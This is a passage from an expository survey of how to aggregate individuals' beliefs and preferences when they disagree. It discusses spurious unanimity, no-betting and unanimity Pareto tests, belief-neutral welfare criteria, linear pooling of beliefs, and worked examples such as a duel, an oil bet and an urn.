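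Mongin concludes that when unanimity is spurious, the aggregator need not adopt either the shared preference or its opposite. A story from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) illustrates this, with numbers from Dietrich. Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel, and each is 85% sure that he would win. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Victory is worth 1 to either man, while defeat is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second, who does not mind dying. Both want to fight, since the duel's expected value is 0.1 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

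The men's utilities sum to 1 if the first man wins and −4 if the second does. An aggregator who adds utilities will therefore favour the duel only if they think the first man has more than an 80% chance of winning. An aggregator who thinks the men are evenly matched will oppose the duel, and one who shares the first man's forecast will support it, so the men's agreement does not determine the verdict in either case.

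Mongin's argument does not depend on the impossibility theorem. Anyone who uses the theorem to reject the Pareto principle must first defend the view that the aggregator should maximise expected utility, but his argument requires only that the aggregator have reasons. He concedes that it is less sharp than a theorem. It also suggests a way around the impossibility, because the proof works only if the Pareto principle covers at least one genuine and one spurious agreement. Gilboa and colleagues therefore limited the principle to choices that involve identical beliefs, although Mongin had already argued from an urn example that even agreement about probabilities can mislead.

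### Conflicting reasons without uncertainty

Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group, the cynics, want the old ways gone but would rather the poor stayed as they are, because better-off people make heavier political demands. The other, the sentimentalists, want the poor to be more comfortable but would regret the loss of tradition. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks it does more good than harm. Mongin again denies that their agreement binds the aggregator, who would have to decide whether the two effects together are good or bad.

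This seems to prove too much. Someone who buys a bicycle for £100 would rather get it for free, and the seller would rather get the money and keep the bicycle. They want opposite things from each part of the deal, yet most people would see their agreement as a good reason to allow it, and even to help it along. Mongin could answer that the buyer and seller care only about their own possessions, while the cynics and the sentimentalists disagree about what their society should be like. That would exempt the bicycle sale from the objection, but political compromises would still be suspect, since people often support a package because of different parts of it.

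A better reason to treat the two bridge stories differently is that only the original requires someone to be wrong about the facts. Say the cynics value the end of tradition at 5 and the comfort of the poor at −2, while the sentimentalists value them at −3 and 6. Both groups gain 3 from the bridge, so any weighted sum of their utilities favours it, and neither group need be mistaken about anything. In the original story, one group or the other will not get what it hoped for. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, gives the usual rationale for relaxing the Pareto principle, which is that when people assess the likelihood of events differently, at least one of them must be mistaken. This makes factual error a more convincing ground for discounting an agreement than conflict between reasons in general.

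Differences in values are hard to separate from differences in beliefs, however. Mongin reports an objection by John Broome and others that no outcome is really final, because what follows from it is uncertain. The cynics' dislike of comfort depends on a prediction about how the poor will behave once they have it. If the sentimentalists doubt that prediction, a fuller description of the outcomes would turn the apparent difference in values into a difference in beliefs.

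### Consent and paternalism

Mongin partly accepts what many people would say, that unanimous consent has authority whatever lies behind it, but distinguishes what people decide from what they prefer. Under the principle of democratic sovereignty, a decision is legitimate because the people made it. The unanimous election of a president would be legitimate even if some voters preferred a rival and voted strategically. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity creates a problem for this principle, but not one serious enough to call it into question. A vote in L for the bridge might therefore have an authority that a survey of preferences lacks. Similarly, Mongin's criticism applies when the friend only works out from Ada's and Ben's tastes and forecasts that they would both like the plan, rather than when they tell her to book it.

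Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, raises the issue of consent for financial markets. Two investors want to trade with each other, and both know that they are doing so purely because their beliefs differ. If nobody else bears any cost, he asks, are there conditions under which society should try to stop them? *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three conditions for a regulator that wants to be consistent and to leave beneficial trade alone:

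- It does not object to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it does not object to several unrelated trades of that kind, it does not object to them side by side.
- If it does not object to two unrelated trades side by side, it does not object to either one alone.

The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade. But this result concerns what to prohibit, while Mongin's argument concerns what an aggregator has reason to choose for people. An aggregator can let two adults bet with each other and still decline to place the bet for them. Similarly, the organisation that refuses to pay for L's bridge isn't forbidding anyone to build it.

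The charge of paternalism is harder to avoid when the aggregator makes the choice. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, examines this charge using an investment whose profits two people would share equally. The project returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the first event a 90% chance and the second 10%, and the other reverses these figures. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, just short of the 10% needed to break even, and neither wants to invest. An aggregator that averages their forecasts for each event gives each a 50% chance, calculates a 25% chance of success, and invests.

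Nehring assumes that the investors already know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss, so the aggregator can't claim to be better informed. An aggregator who overrules them is telling both that they should hold different beliefs given the information they have. Nehring defends the investors by arguing that rational people can disagree, so their disagreement does not prove that either has made a mistake, and that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. He finds the case for deferring to the investors strong and expects most economists to agree.

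Nehring reaches a different verdict if the two people are trustees investing for a child. Trustees have no personal stake in the money and no right to make mistakes with it, so their preferences carry no weight of their own and their forecasts serve only as evidence for the group's decision. He argues that the group may then rightly invest even though both trustees think it should not. He admits this is somewhat paradoxical, since either of them would be right to decline as sole trustee.

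On this view, whether the aggregator should defer depends on whose interests are at stake. The people of L are choosing partly for themselves and partly for their children, which puts them somewhere between the investors and the trustees. Ada and Ben are deciding about their own Saturday, so Nehring's defences apply to them. But his investors share a single interest, whereas Ada and Ben want different treats. If the friend turns down their plan, she is second-guessing their forecasts and also weighing one person's gain against the other's loss, which any aggregator has to do.

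### Whether anyone can tell what people believe

An aggregator can call an agreement spurious only if it knows what people believe. Mongin assumed that it does, excluding state-dependent utility in a footnote. If utility can vary with the state, different beliefs can fit the same preferences, as they did with the £10 bets on rain. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that with two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 will fit. Baccelli (2015) recounts in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that the economist Edi Karni has often stressed how easy it is to construct an alternative description. One multiplies a state's probability by some factor, divides the utilities in that state by the same factor, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

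The same move can remove Ada and Ben's disagreement about the weather. Suppose both put the chance of rain at 50% and have the following utilities.

| Treat | Ada, dry | Ada, rain | Ben, dry | Ben, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 14 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Dinner | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8 | 12 |

The plan of a concert if it is dry and dinner if it rains is still worth 8.2 to Ada and 7.6 to Ben, and both rank every other act as they did before, but now they agree about the weather. Ada cares more about what happens on a dry day and Ben about what happens on a wet one, so the plan gives each of them their favourite treat when it matters more to them. It also produces more total utility than the reverse plan in either weather, with 17.2 against 13.6 if it is dry and 14.4 against 10.8 if it rains. If this is the true description, an aggregator who dismissed their agreement as spurious would be rejecting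 a good compromise.

Baccelli develops an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two equally likely. If she died, he would enjoy money only half as much. His bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, but someone using Savage's method to infer his beliefs from them would conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, they would conclude that he considers her death impossible.

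Sprumont takes such cases as a reason to keep the Pareto principle. He argues that Savage's probabilities are an abstract system of weights, which may reflect how likely a person thinks an event is but may also reflect other things. Where they reflect other things, nobody's weights can be wrong, and it is dangerous to override what everyone wants. He accepts that people disagree about likelihoods and that the Pareto principle is problematic when they do. But he wants a theory that can separate judgments of likelihood from the rest of a person's weights before anyone relaxes the principle.

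How damaging this is depends on what a belief is. If a belief is only a number in a formula that summarises someone's choices, there is no fact about whether Ada and Ben disagree about the weather. Tsakas (2023) treats accurate measurement of people's actual beliefs as a practical problem for research and policy, which presupposes that people have beliefs to measure. Mongin also needs this kind of assumption, because he treats probabilities and utilities as people's reasons. Brandl's *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) states explicitly that principles that refer to beliefs are meaningful only if the probabilities and utilities are the person's actual rationale for the preference.

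The aggregator can then look for evidence beyond choices. The most direct way is to ask people what they expect. Baccelli favours a less direct method, devised by Karni and David Schmeidler. Mr Smith compares hypothetical prospects such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", with the chances stated so that his own forecast doesn't affect his answers. His answers show how much he values money in each case, and combining them with his bets then gives his probabilities. The method can't recover his belief if money would be worthless to him after his wife's death, but his answers would reveal that this is the problem. Since nobody can choose whether the operation succeeds, the method relies on what people say they would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way if the person can't influence the event.

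The friend can ask Ada and Ben what weather they expect, and whether a concert would be as much fun in the rain. Such questions are less useful when people have a motive to mislead. Duffie doubts that enforcement agencies could distinguish trades based on differing beliefs from trades that hedge a risk or serve some other useful purpose. In its summary of his paper, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) adds that if market-makers or regulators had to work out customers' motives, trading would slow down and managing risk would become harder.

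## Pareto principles that exclude bets

An aggregator who can't find out why people want a deal can still ask whether the deal would make sense if they agreed about the facts. In the 2010s economists turned this question into formal tests meant to stop a bet from counting as an improvement merely because both sides want it, without ruling out ordinary trade.

### Swapping fruit and betting on oil

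*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler 2014) compares two exchanges. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Alice, and a banana is worth two apples to Bob. Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple, and both are better off.

In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected amount of money. Each stakes the dollar, Ann on a high price and Bill on a low one. Each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2 = $1.33, so both prefer the bet to keeping their dollar.

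The two exchanges have the same mathematical form. For the fruit, let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of apples and bananas someone has. For the bet, let x₁ be the money they have if oil is expensive and x₂ the money they have if it is cheap. With a suitable choice of units, Alice and Ann both have the utility ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂, while Bob and Bill have ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂. The difference is that Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while Alice's liking for apples isn't something she could be wrong about.

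Gilboa and colleagues accept some trades between people whose beliefs differ. They describe an entrepreneur who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money on it. A risk-neutral investor puts the chance at 30%, but offers the $1 million she needs in return for half the profit. If the company succeeds, each of them gains $4.5 million, and if it fails, he loses his $1 million. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that she gains from the deal at any chance of success above zero and he gains at any chance above about 18%, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. It moves risk to someone more willing to bear it, whereas Ann and Bill's bet is pure speculation that attracts them only because their beliefs differ.

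### Two tests that start from what people want

Let g be the act people start with and f the act they would have after a deal. A person is *involved* if, in at least one state, they are not indifferent between the outcomes of f and g. Both tests still require everyone involved to strictly prefer f given their own beliefs, and each adds a second condition.

- *No-betting Pareto*, from Gilboa and colleagues, requires that there be some probability function p₀ such that, for every person i involved, Σ p₀(s)uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ p₀(s)uᵢ(g(s)).
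- *Unanimity Pareto*, from Gayer and colleagues, requires the same inequality to hold for every person involved when each person's actual belief in turn takes the place of p₀.

Gayer and colleagues explain the difference using the example of two parents. A mother whose children want to bet with each other might ask them for one consistent story in which they both gain. A father whose daughter wants to bet with a stranger might ask whether she thinks the stranger will gain too. If she doesn't, he may doubt that she is trading in good faith.

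The start-up deal passes both tests, because 30% and 90% are both above 18%. Ann and Bill's bet fails both. If they shared a probability p that oil will be expensive, Ann would expect to gain only if p were above one half, and Bill only if it were below. By Ann's forecast, Bill is giving up a dollar for an expected 67 cents.

Any bet between people whose wealth is otherwise certain fails in the same way if nobody enjoys risk. Someone who doesn't enjoy risk would give up a certain sum only for a larger expected sum. A bet only moves money between people, so under a shared belief it can't raise everyone's expected sum.

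Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a shared belief of the required kind exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people involved, the deal raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. If everyone gains in expectation under p₀, any weighted sum of their utilities also rises in expectation, so it must rise in at least one state. The converse follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. With equal weights, Ann and Bill's utilities add up to 2 in both states, with or without the bet, so no shared belief can support it.

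An aggregator can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, so it avoids much of the difficulty of telling beliefs from tastes. If people volunteer for a deal, the first condition holds, and the second depends only on their utilities. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can check the second condition quickly by linear programming. The unanimity test also requires knowing everyone's beliefs.

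### A test that ignores what people want

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, assume that the aggregator knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but doesn't know which belief is right. The aggregator therefore considers every mixture of people's beliefs, h₁p₁ + … + hₙpₙ, where the h's are non-negative and sum to one, and disregards what people prefer under their own beliefs. The paper's *belief-neutral* criterion has two versions.

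- In the welfare version, the aggregator first fixes weights on people's utilities. Option x is superior to y if the weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high for x under every mixture, and strictly higher under at least one.
- In the Pareto version, y is inefficient if, under every mixture, some other way of sharing out the available resources would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone's. The better alternative may vary with the mixture. Option y is efficient if there is no such alternative under any mixture.

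Ann and Bill's bet is acceptable by this criterion. They have $2 in total whatever happens to oil, and both are risk-neutral, so no other division of the money could help one without hurting the other. Betting and not betting are both efficient, and with equal weights they tie.

The result changes if the bet uses something up or if the people dislike risk. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their money and they stake 60 cents each. Ann's expected utility rises from 1 to ⅔√1.6 + ⅓√0.4, or about 1.05, and so does Bill's, so they still want to bet. But whatever happens to the price, the winner's utility is about 1.26 and the loser's about 0.63, for a total of about 1.90, compared with 2 without the bet. If their utilities are weighted equally, not betting is superior under every mixture of their beliefs.

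### Insurance at a price that one side thinks too high

Suppose Ada sells umbrellas and Ben sells ice cream. Ada will earn £900 and Ben £100 if it rains on Saturday, and the reverse if it stays dry. As before, Ada puts the chance of rain at 30% and Ben at 60%. Let each person's utility be the square root of their income in hundreds of pounds, so that £100 is worth 1 and £900 is worth 3. They consider pooling their takings so that Ada gets £600 and Ben gets £400 whatever the weather.

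The deal would raise Ben's expected utility from 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 to 2, and Ada's from 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 to 2.45. Both want the deal, and it passes the no-betting test because both would gain if they agreed on any chance of rain between 50% and 72%. It fails the unanimity test because, by Ada's forecast, Ben's expected utility is already 2.4 without the deal, so she must think the insurance would make him worse off. The deal is superior under the welfare version of the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights, since their utilities add up to 4.45 with it and 4 without it, whether or not it rains.

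Gayer and colleagues studied cases like this one, with two states, a fixed total income and two people who are equally averse to risk. If a deal makes both people's incomes less variable, the no-betting and unanimity tests can give different results only if the deal shifts each person's income toward the state that they think is likelier than the other person does. Here, the deal gives Ben more money if it rains, and he thinks rain is likelier than Ada does. The deal is real insurance, but Ben and Ada each think their own gain from it is larger than the other thinks it is.

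| Deal | No-betting | Unanimity | Belief-neutral, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill's one-dollar bet | Unranked | Unranked | Tie |
| The 60-cent bet, if they dislike risk | Unranked | Unranked | Worse than no deal |
| Investment in the start-up | Better than no deal | Better than no deal | Better than no deal |
| Ada and Ben's insurance | Better than no deal | Unranked | Better than no deal |

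### What stays unranked

Failing the no-betting or unanimity test does not make a deal worse than no deal. Ann and Bill both want their bet, so not betting can't dominate it either.

Brunnermeier and colleagues think the no-betting test is too weak. They retell a story in which the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson bet $100 on whether a pillow contains natural down or an artificial filling. Joe is 90% sure it is down, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner has to pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35, but together they will be $50 poorer whoever is right. The bet is therefore inefficient by the belief-neutral criterion, whereas the no-betting test leaves it unranked.

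Gilboa and colleagues reply that they don't want to call an option inferior when the people concerned, judging by their own beliefs, would choose it. They therefore don't call the pillow bet inferior, although an aggregator can see that it wastes money without knowing anything about pillows. But the bolder criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues can override a unanimous preference. They apply it to drivers who all know the overall accident rate, although each is sure of being spared. Suppose that 10 drivers in 1,000 will crash, that a crash without a seat belt does £10,000 of harm, and that wearing a belt is a nuisance worth £50. Nobody wants to wear one. Under every mixture of their beliefs, however, going without belts costs the group £100,000 and wearing them costs £50,000, so the criterion ranks a rule that makes everyone wear a belt as superior. The verdict is convincing here because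 the drivers agree on the number of crashes, so at least some of them must be wrong about themselves.

When the total depends on who is right, the belief-neutral criterion may give no ranking. Suppose that getting rid of the pillow is worth $100 if it is poisonous, and that Bob is 90% sure it is. Cutting it open then has an expected loss of $35 under Joe's belief and an expected gain of $85 under Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to choose an efficient option if there is one, avoid inefficient options, and otherwise leave the market alone.

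### Justifying a deal by a belief that nobody holds

The no-betting test allows any shared belief, including one that everybody rejects. Gilboa and colleagues give an example with two investors, Abigail and Bart, who each have 2 units of money. A joint venture would leave Abigail with 3 and Bart with 0 in state 1, Abigail with 0 and Bart with 3 in state 2, and each of them with 4 in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart of state 2, so both want to invest. The venture passes the test because both would gain if the three states were equally likely. Yet it looks like a bet, and a wasteful one, since in the first two states they would have 3 units between them instead of 4. By the same logic, someone could make any bet pass by adding a far-fetched state in which it makes everyone extremely happy.

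Gilboa and colleagues answer that at least one investor is badly wrong, so an observer may reasonably doubt even the investors' shared belief that state 3 is impossible. They admit that one must then choose the states carefully.

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, restricts the hypothetical belief instead. It must match the participants' probabilities wherever they all agree, and no participant may expect to lose under it. In Qu's version of the pillow story, Alice and Bob both give goose down a 10% chance, but Alice thinks the filling is probably polyester and Bob thinks it is probably ordinary feathers. They will share a profit of $60 if it is goose down. Otherwise, one of them wins $10, and the other loses $10 and pays $90 for the ruined pillow. Both could expect to gain if goose down had a 70% chance, so the bet passes the no-betting test. It fails Qu's test because,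 at the agreed 10%, their combined expected loss is $75, so at least one of them must expect to lose.

Qu's condition also blocks Abigail and Bart's venture, because both give state 3 a probability of zero. But it works only when people agree exactly. If Abigail gave state 3 a probability of 0.1% and Bart 0.2%, they would no longer agree on the probability of any uncertain event, and equal probabilities for the three states would be admissible again. The belief-neutral and unanimity tests don't have this weakness, since they use only the participants' own beliefs and mixtures of them. Qu objects that those tests would block many more trades and might reduce economic activity.

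### Losing insurance and information

The unanimity test can block useful insurance. Any plan to pool Ada's and Ben's takings and pay each a fixed income would fail it. By Ada's forecast, Ben should refuse anything below £576, and by Ben's forecast, Ada should refuse anything below £484. Those minimums add up to £1,060, but only £1,000 is available. Ada and Ben could still partly insure each other. For example, if Ada paid Ben £150 when it rained and he paid her £100 when it didn't, both would gain by either forecast.

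The no-betting test is more lenient, but it too can exclude insurance that people have good reason to want when they are unsure of the probabilities. Suppose one farmer will earn $4 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another will earn $4 if it is dry and nothing otherwise. A broker offers each a guaranteed $1.50 in exchange for their earnings, and keeps the remaining dollar. If both farmers are risk-neutral, no single probability of rain makes the offer attractive to both, because the offer lowers their combined income from $4 to $3. But suppose they think the probability could be anything from 20% to 80%, and each judges an option by its worst expected value in that range. Going without the broker is then worth 80 cents to each, so both prefer the guaranteed $1.50.

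Gilboa and Samuelson (2021), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, extend the test to such people. A deal passes if there is one shared *set* of probability functions such that everyone, judging by the worst case in the set, finds the deal at least as good as the starting point. The test still excludes ordinary bets, because when everyone's starting position is the same in every state, a shared set can justify a deal only if a single shared probability function can.

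Many real trades combine insurance with speculation. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider two traders with opposite risks who also disagree about which state is likelier. In a free market they trade past the point of full insurance, which is inefficient. Having no market is also inefficient, because the original risks remain. If those risks are large and the disagreement is small, closing the market to prevent speculation would do more harm than good.

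Speculation can also encourage research. In another of their models, one trader can pay to learn whether the traders' incomes are at risk, and that trader's offers reveal the answer to the other side for free. When the two share beliefs, the information is worth exactly twice as much to the pair as to the buyer, so the buyer may decline it even when its value to the pair exceeds its price. A disagreement about the states gives the buyer the hope of a speculative profit, which may make up for the missing incentive. But greater disagreement also leads to more speculation, which makes the traders' incomes more volatile and reduces the information's value to the pair. With enough disagreement, the buyer may pay for research that isn't worth its cost. A test applied to each trade separately will miss these effects unless the description of the outcomes includes them.

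### From comparing options to choosing one

Like Nehring, Gilboa and colleagues see less reason to defer to those who manage other people's money. They imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank to name a single belief under which neither loses from a proposed swap. The regulator would also have to specify how much each institution should dislike risk, and Gilboa and colleagues are cautious about recommending policy.

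Such a regulator only has to approve or reject a proposal. The no-betting test is less useful to an aggregator that has to pick an option, because the outcome can depend on where people start. The test gives no reason to place Ann and Bill's bet if they still have their dollars, or to cancel it if they have already placed it.

An aggregator that checks deals one at a time may also approve a combination that it would reject as a whole. Gayer and colleagues construct two successive deals between two people. Both people would gain from the first at a shared probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and from the second at one between 3/5 and 2/3. Together, the deals amount to a pure bet, which no single probability supports. This can't happen if people start with wealth that doesn't vary by state and each deal only redistributes the money available in each state. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What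 were you thinking?*, study the related question of which valuations of uncertain acts one decision model can justify together, as when someone asks a fund manager what she believed when she priced her assets.

Unanimity Pareto avoids this problem, since if B improves on A and C improves on B, then C always improves on A, but it leaves even more pairs of options unranked. To rank every pair, an aggregator needs a belief and a utility function of its own, or some other complete rule. For this purpose, Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose another weakened Pareto condition, "belief-proof" Pareto. They want it to be compatible with a rule that takes separate weighted averages of people's utilities and beliefs.

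## Merging beliefs and utilities separately

To rank every option for Ada and Ben, the friend needs both a utility function and a forecast. Under the ex post approach, she adds up their utilities and supplies the forecast herself. Hammond compared this approach with the ex ante one in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (1981), well before Mongin proved his impossibility theorem.

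### The ex post approach

An ex post aggregator ranks f at least as high as g if, in every state, everyone would find the outcome of f at least as good as the outcome of g. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the ex post criterion as combining this principle with a theory of rational choice for society. With equal weights, the friend would therefore refuse to book the plan with the tedious phone call, even though Ada and Ben both want it, because it lowers total utility in either weather.

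The approach gives much less guidance on where the belief should come from. The friend's choice between the beach and the museum depended on whether she used Ada's forecast or Ben's, and the approach doesn't require her to use either. A planner who already wanted a particular result could choose a belief that leads to it.

The approach keeps the additive form of utilitarianism, but *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) points out that it also does not make explicit how to give priority to the worst-off, or how far doing so would override people's own preferences.

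### Averaging beliefs as well as utilities

In their 2004 paper on the duel, Gilboa and colleagues tied the aggregator's belief to the principals' beliefs. They call an act a *lottery* if all the principals agree on the probability of each of its outcomes. If Ada and Ben agree about a spinner but disagree about rain, a prize that depends on the spinner is a lottery, but a concert that happens only if it rains is not. Their *restricted Pareto* condition applies only to lotteries, and requires the aggregator to be indifferent between two of them if every principal is.

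The theorem assumes that everyone maximises expected utility and that events are finely divisible, as in Savage's framework. Restricted Pareto then holds if and only if, apart from a constant in the utility function,

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ and p₀ = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Merging beliefs in this way is called *linear pooling*. The formula for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies when people agree on the odds. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover bets on events that people disagree about, yet it constrains the aggregator's beliefs about those events.

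Suppose Ada and Ben both give some event a probability of 50%. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Restricted Pareto requires the friend to be indifferent too, so she must also give the event a probability of 50%.

Suppose Ada gives rain a 30% chance both this Saturday and next Saturday, while Ben gives it 60% on each day. Ada, Ben and the friend all consider a certain coin fair whatever the weather. A combined event occurs if the coin lands heads and it rains this Saturday, or if it lands tails and next Saturday is dry. Ada gives this event a probability of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7, and Ben gives it ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4. Both come to 50%, so the friend must also say 50%, which she can do only if she thinks rain is equally likely on the two Saturdays.

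Her probability for any event therefore depends only on Ada's and Ben's probabilities for it. Similar mixtures show that this dependence is linear, and the weights sum to one because all three are certain that some state will occur.

The theorem barely restricts the weights. Without further conditions, they can be negative. For example, a weight of 2 for Ada and −1 for Ben would make the friend certain it will stay dry. One person can have all the weight, and a principal can have different weights in the belief and the utility function. If the friend weights both forecasts and both utilities equally, she puts the chance of rain at 45%. The beach then scores 0.55 × 18 = 9.9, against 12 for the museum, so she chooses the museum.

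Gilboa and colleagues also apply their result to politics. They argue that the impossibility theorems do not excuse a government elected by a narrow majority from trying to represent everyone else. The theorems seem to show that nobody can merge the preferences of a whole society, but they rely on a Pareto principle that Gilboa and colleagues consider too broad.

### Fixing the weights

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, argues for a rule that takes the plain average of people's beliefs and adds up their utilities with equal weights, after rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. The rule leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all acts.

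Harsanyi studied one fixed set of preferences, as did Gilboa and colleagues. Brandl asks how the aggregator's ranking should change when people's preferences do, and assumes a society of at least three people. Suppose the aggregator is indifferent between f and g, and someone who used to be indifferent about everything comes to prefer f. One of Brandl's conditions says that the aggregator should then prefer f too. To exclude spurious agreement, the condition applies only if the person's new belief and the aggregator's old one assign the same probability to each outcome of f and of g.

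Another condition weakens Arrow's axiom that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Brandl lets the aggregator also consider how strongly people prefer an option, as shown by their choices among gambles. The aggregator may ignore an act only if everyone is indifferent between it and another act that the aggregator does consider. The remaining conditions include treating all people alike, which makes the weights equal.

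Ada's and Ben's utilities for the outing already run from 0 to 10, so the rule gives the museum again. But rescaling makes the result depend on which outcomes are listed. Adding a trip to Paris, which Ada values at 100 and Ben likes no more than the museum, lowers Ada's rescaled utilities to 0.1 for a dry day at the beach and 0.02 for the museum, while Ben's stay at 0.8 and 1. The museum now beats even a guaranteed dry day at the beach, by 1.02 to 0.9, although the trip to Paris isn't available.

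### Averaging imprecise beliefs

A person who can say only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 30% has no single number to average. Danan and colleagues represent such beliefs as sets of probability distributions and prove a version of the averaging theorem for them. If the aggregator follows unanimous preferences only where nobody's tastes conflict, every distribution in its set must be a weighted average of distributions from the principals' sets. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* reaches a similar conclusion and also covers the case in which the aggregator rules out nobody's belief.

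Kurata and Nakamura object that this still lets the aggregator discard too much. Suppose the politicians Ann and Bob now want the same thing, and a reform is worth 30 to both in state A and −70 in state B. The reform beats the status quo, worth 0, only if the probability of A is above 70%. Ann considers anything from 60% to 80% plausible, and Bob anything from 20% to 30%. Neither would say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet an aggregator that took 80% from Ann's range as its only probability for A would favour the reform.

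Kurata and Nakamura therefore require the aggregator to respect shared doubts of this kind when tastes don't conflict. They prove that its utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. They also prove that, for every way of choosing one plausible distribution from each person's set, the aggregator's set must contain at least one weighted average of the chosen distributions. If the choice is 60% for Ann and 30% for Bob, the aggregator's set must include some figure between 30% and 60%, and the reform has a negative expected value at every such figure.

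Here a single figure such as 45% would be enough, because it lies between Ann's and Bob's whichever figures they pick. But if Ann and Bob both considered everything from 20% to 80% plausible, they could both pick 20% or both pick 80%, so the aggregator would have to include the whole range and could not settle on a precise forecast while they remained unsure. It would also be unable to rank some acts without an additional rule, such as scoring each act by a mixture of its best and worst expected utilities.

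Kurata and Nakamura extend the results beyond cases where tastes do not conflict to people whose tastes differ somewhat, which matters because few people have identical tastes. They show that the aggregator can also respect agreements that survive an imaginary exchange of beliefs, in which each person evaluates the options using everyone else's plausible distributions as well as their own. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), they prove a parallel theorem for people who agree about the odds but are unsure of their tastes.

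### The urn

Averaging assumes that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the aggregator should too. Mongin used an urn example to show that this can be a mistake. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Ada draws a ball, looks at it privately and puts it back, then Ben does the same. The friend sees neither ball. All three know how the urn works. The event is that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

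If Ada draws a white ball, the total is even only if Ben drew white too, so she puts the chance at 10%. If she draws a black ball, she puts it at 90%. Ben reasons the same way. If both tell the friend 10%, both must have drawn white, so the friend can be certain that the total is even. Yet every linear pool of their beliefs gives 10%, and restricted Pareto requires her to accept that figure because they agree on it.

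Mongin traced the problem to three features of the example. Ada and Ben have different private information, the friend can learn about it only through their probabilities, and they have not told each other those probabilities. If Ada heard Ben's answer, she would realise that he had drawn a white ball and change her answer to 100%, and Ben would do the same if he heard hers. The friend could then safely agree with them. Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of rounds of such exchanges, there is a more complicated example in which unanimity would still mislead.

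Mongin and Pivato later named this problem *complementary ignorance*, where people agree on a probability because each lacks information that another has. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that an aggregator can often recover the missing information from people's beliefs. Ada assigns zero probability to every state in which she drew a black ball, and Ben does the same for his own draw. An aggregator who knew their beliefs well enough to apply restricted Pareto could therefore work out what they had seen.

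Agreement about a probability can also be spurious when nobody has private information. Dietrich imagines British voters who all want to stay in the European Union because they believe that leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Their agreement about the economy rests on opposite beliefs about the advisers, but it still satisfies a condition that requires only agreement about the economy.

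### News before the duel

A second difficulty arises when people learn something new. Under *Bayes' rule*, someone who learns that an event E has occurred should set the probability of every state outside E to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by the old probability of E, so that they again sum to one. Dietrich tested linear pooling against this rule with a three-state version of the duel.

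In state 1, the first man is stronger and would win. In state 2, the second man is stronger and would win. In state 3, they are equally strong, but the second man would win because he has a superior weapon. Not fighting is worth 0 to everyone. Both men then learn there is no superior weapon, which rules out state 3. The table gives equal weight to the two men's utilities and, at each stage, to their beliefs.

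| | Utility if first man wins | Utility if second man wins | Belief before (states 1, 2, 3) | Value of duel before | Belief after (states 1, 2, 3) | Value of duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
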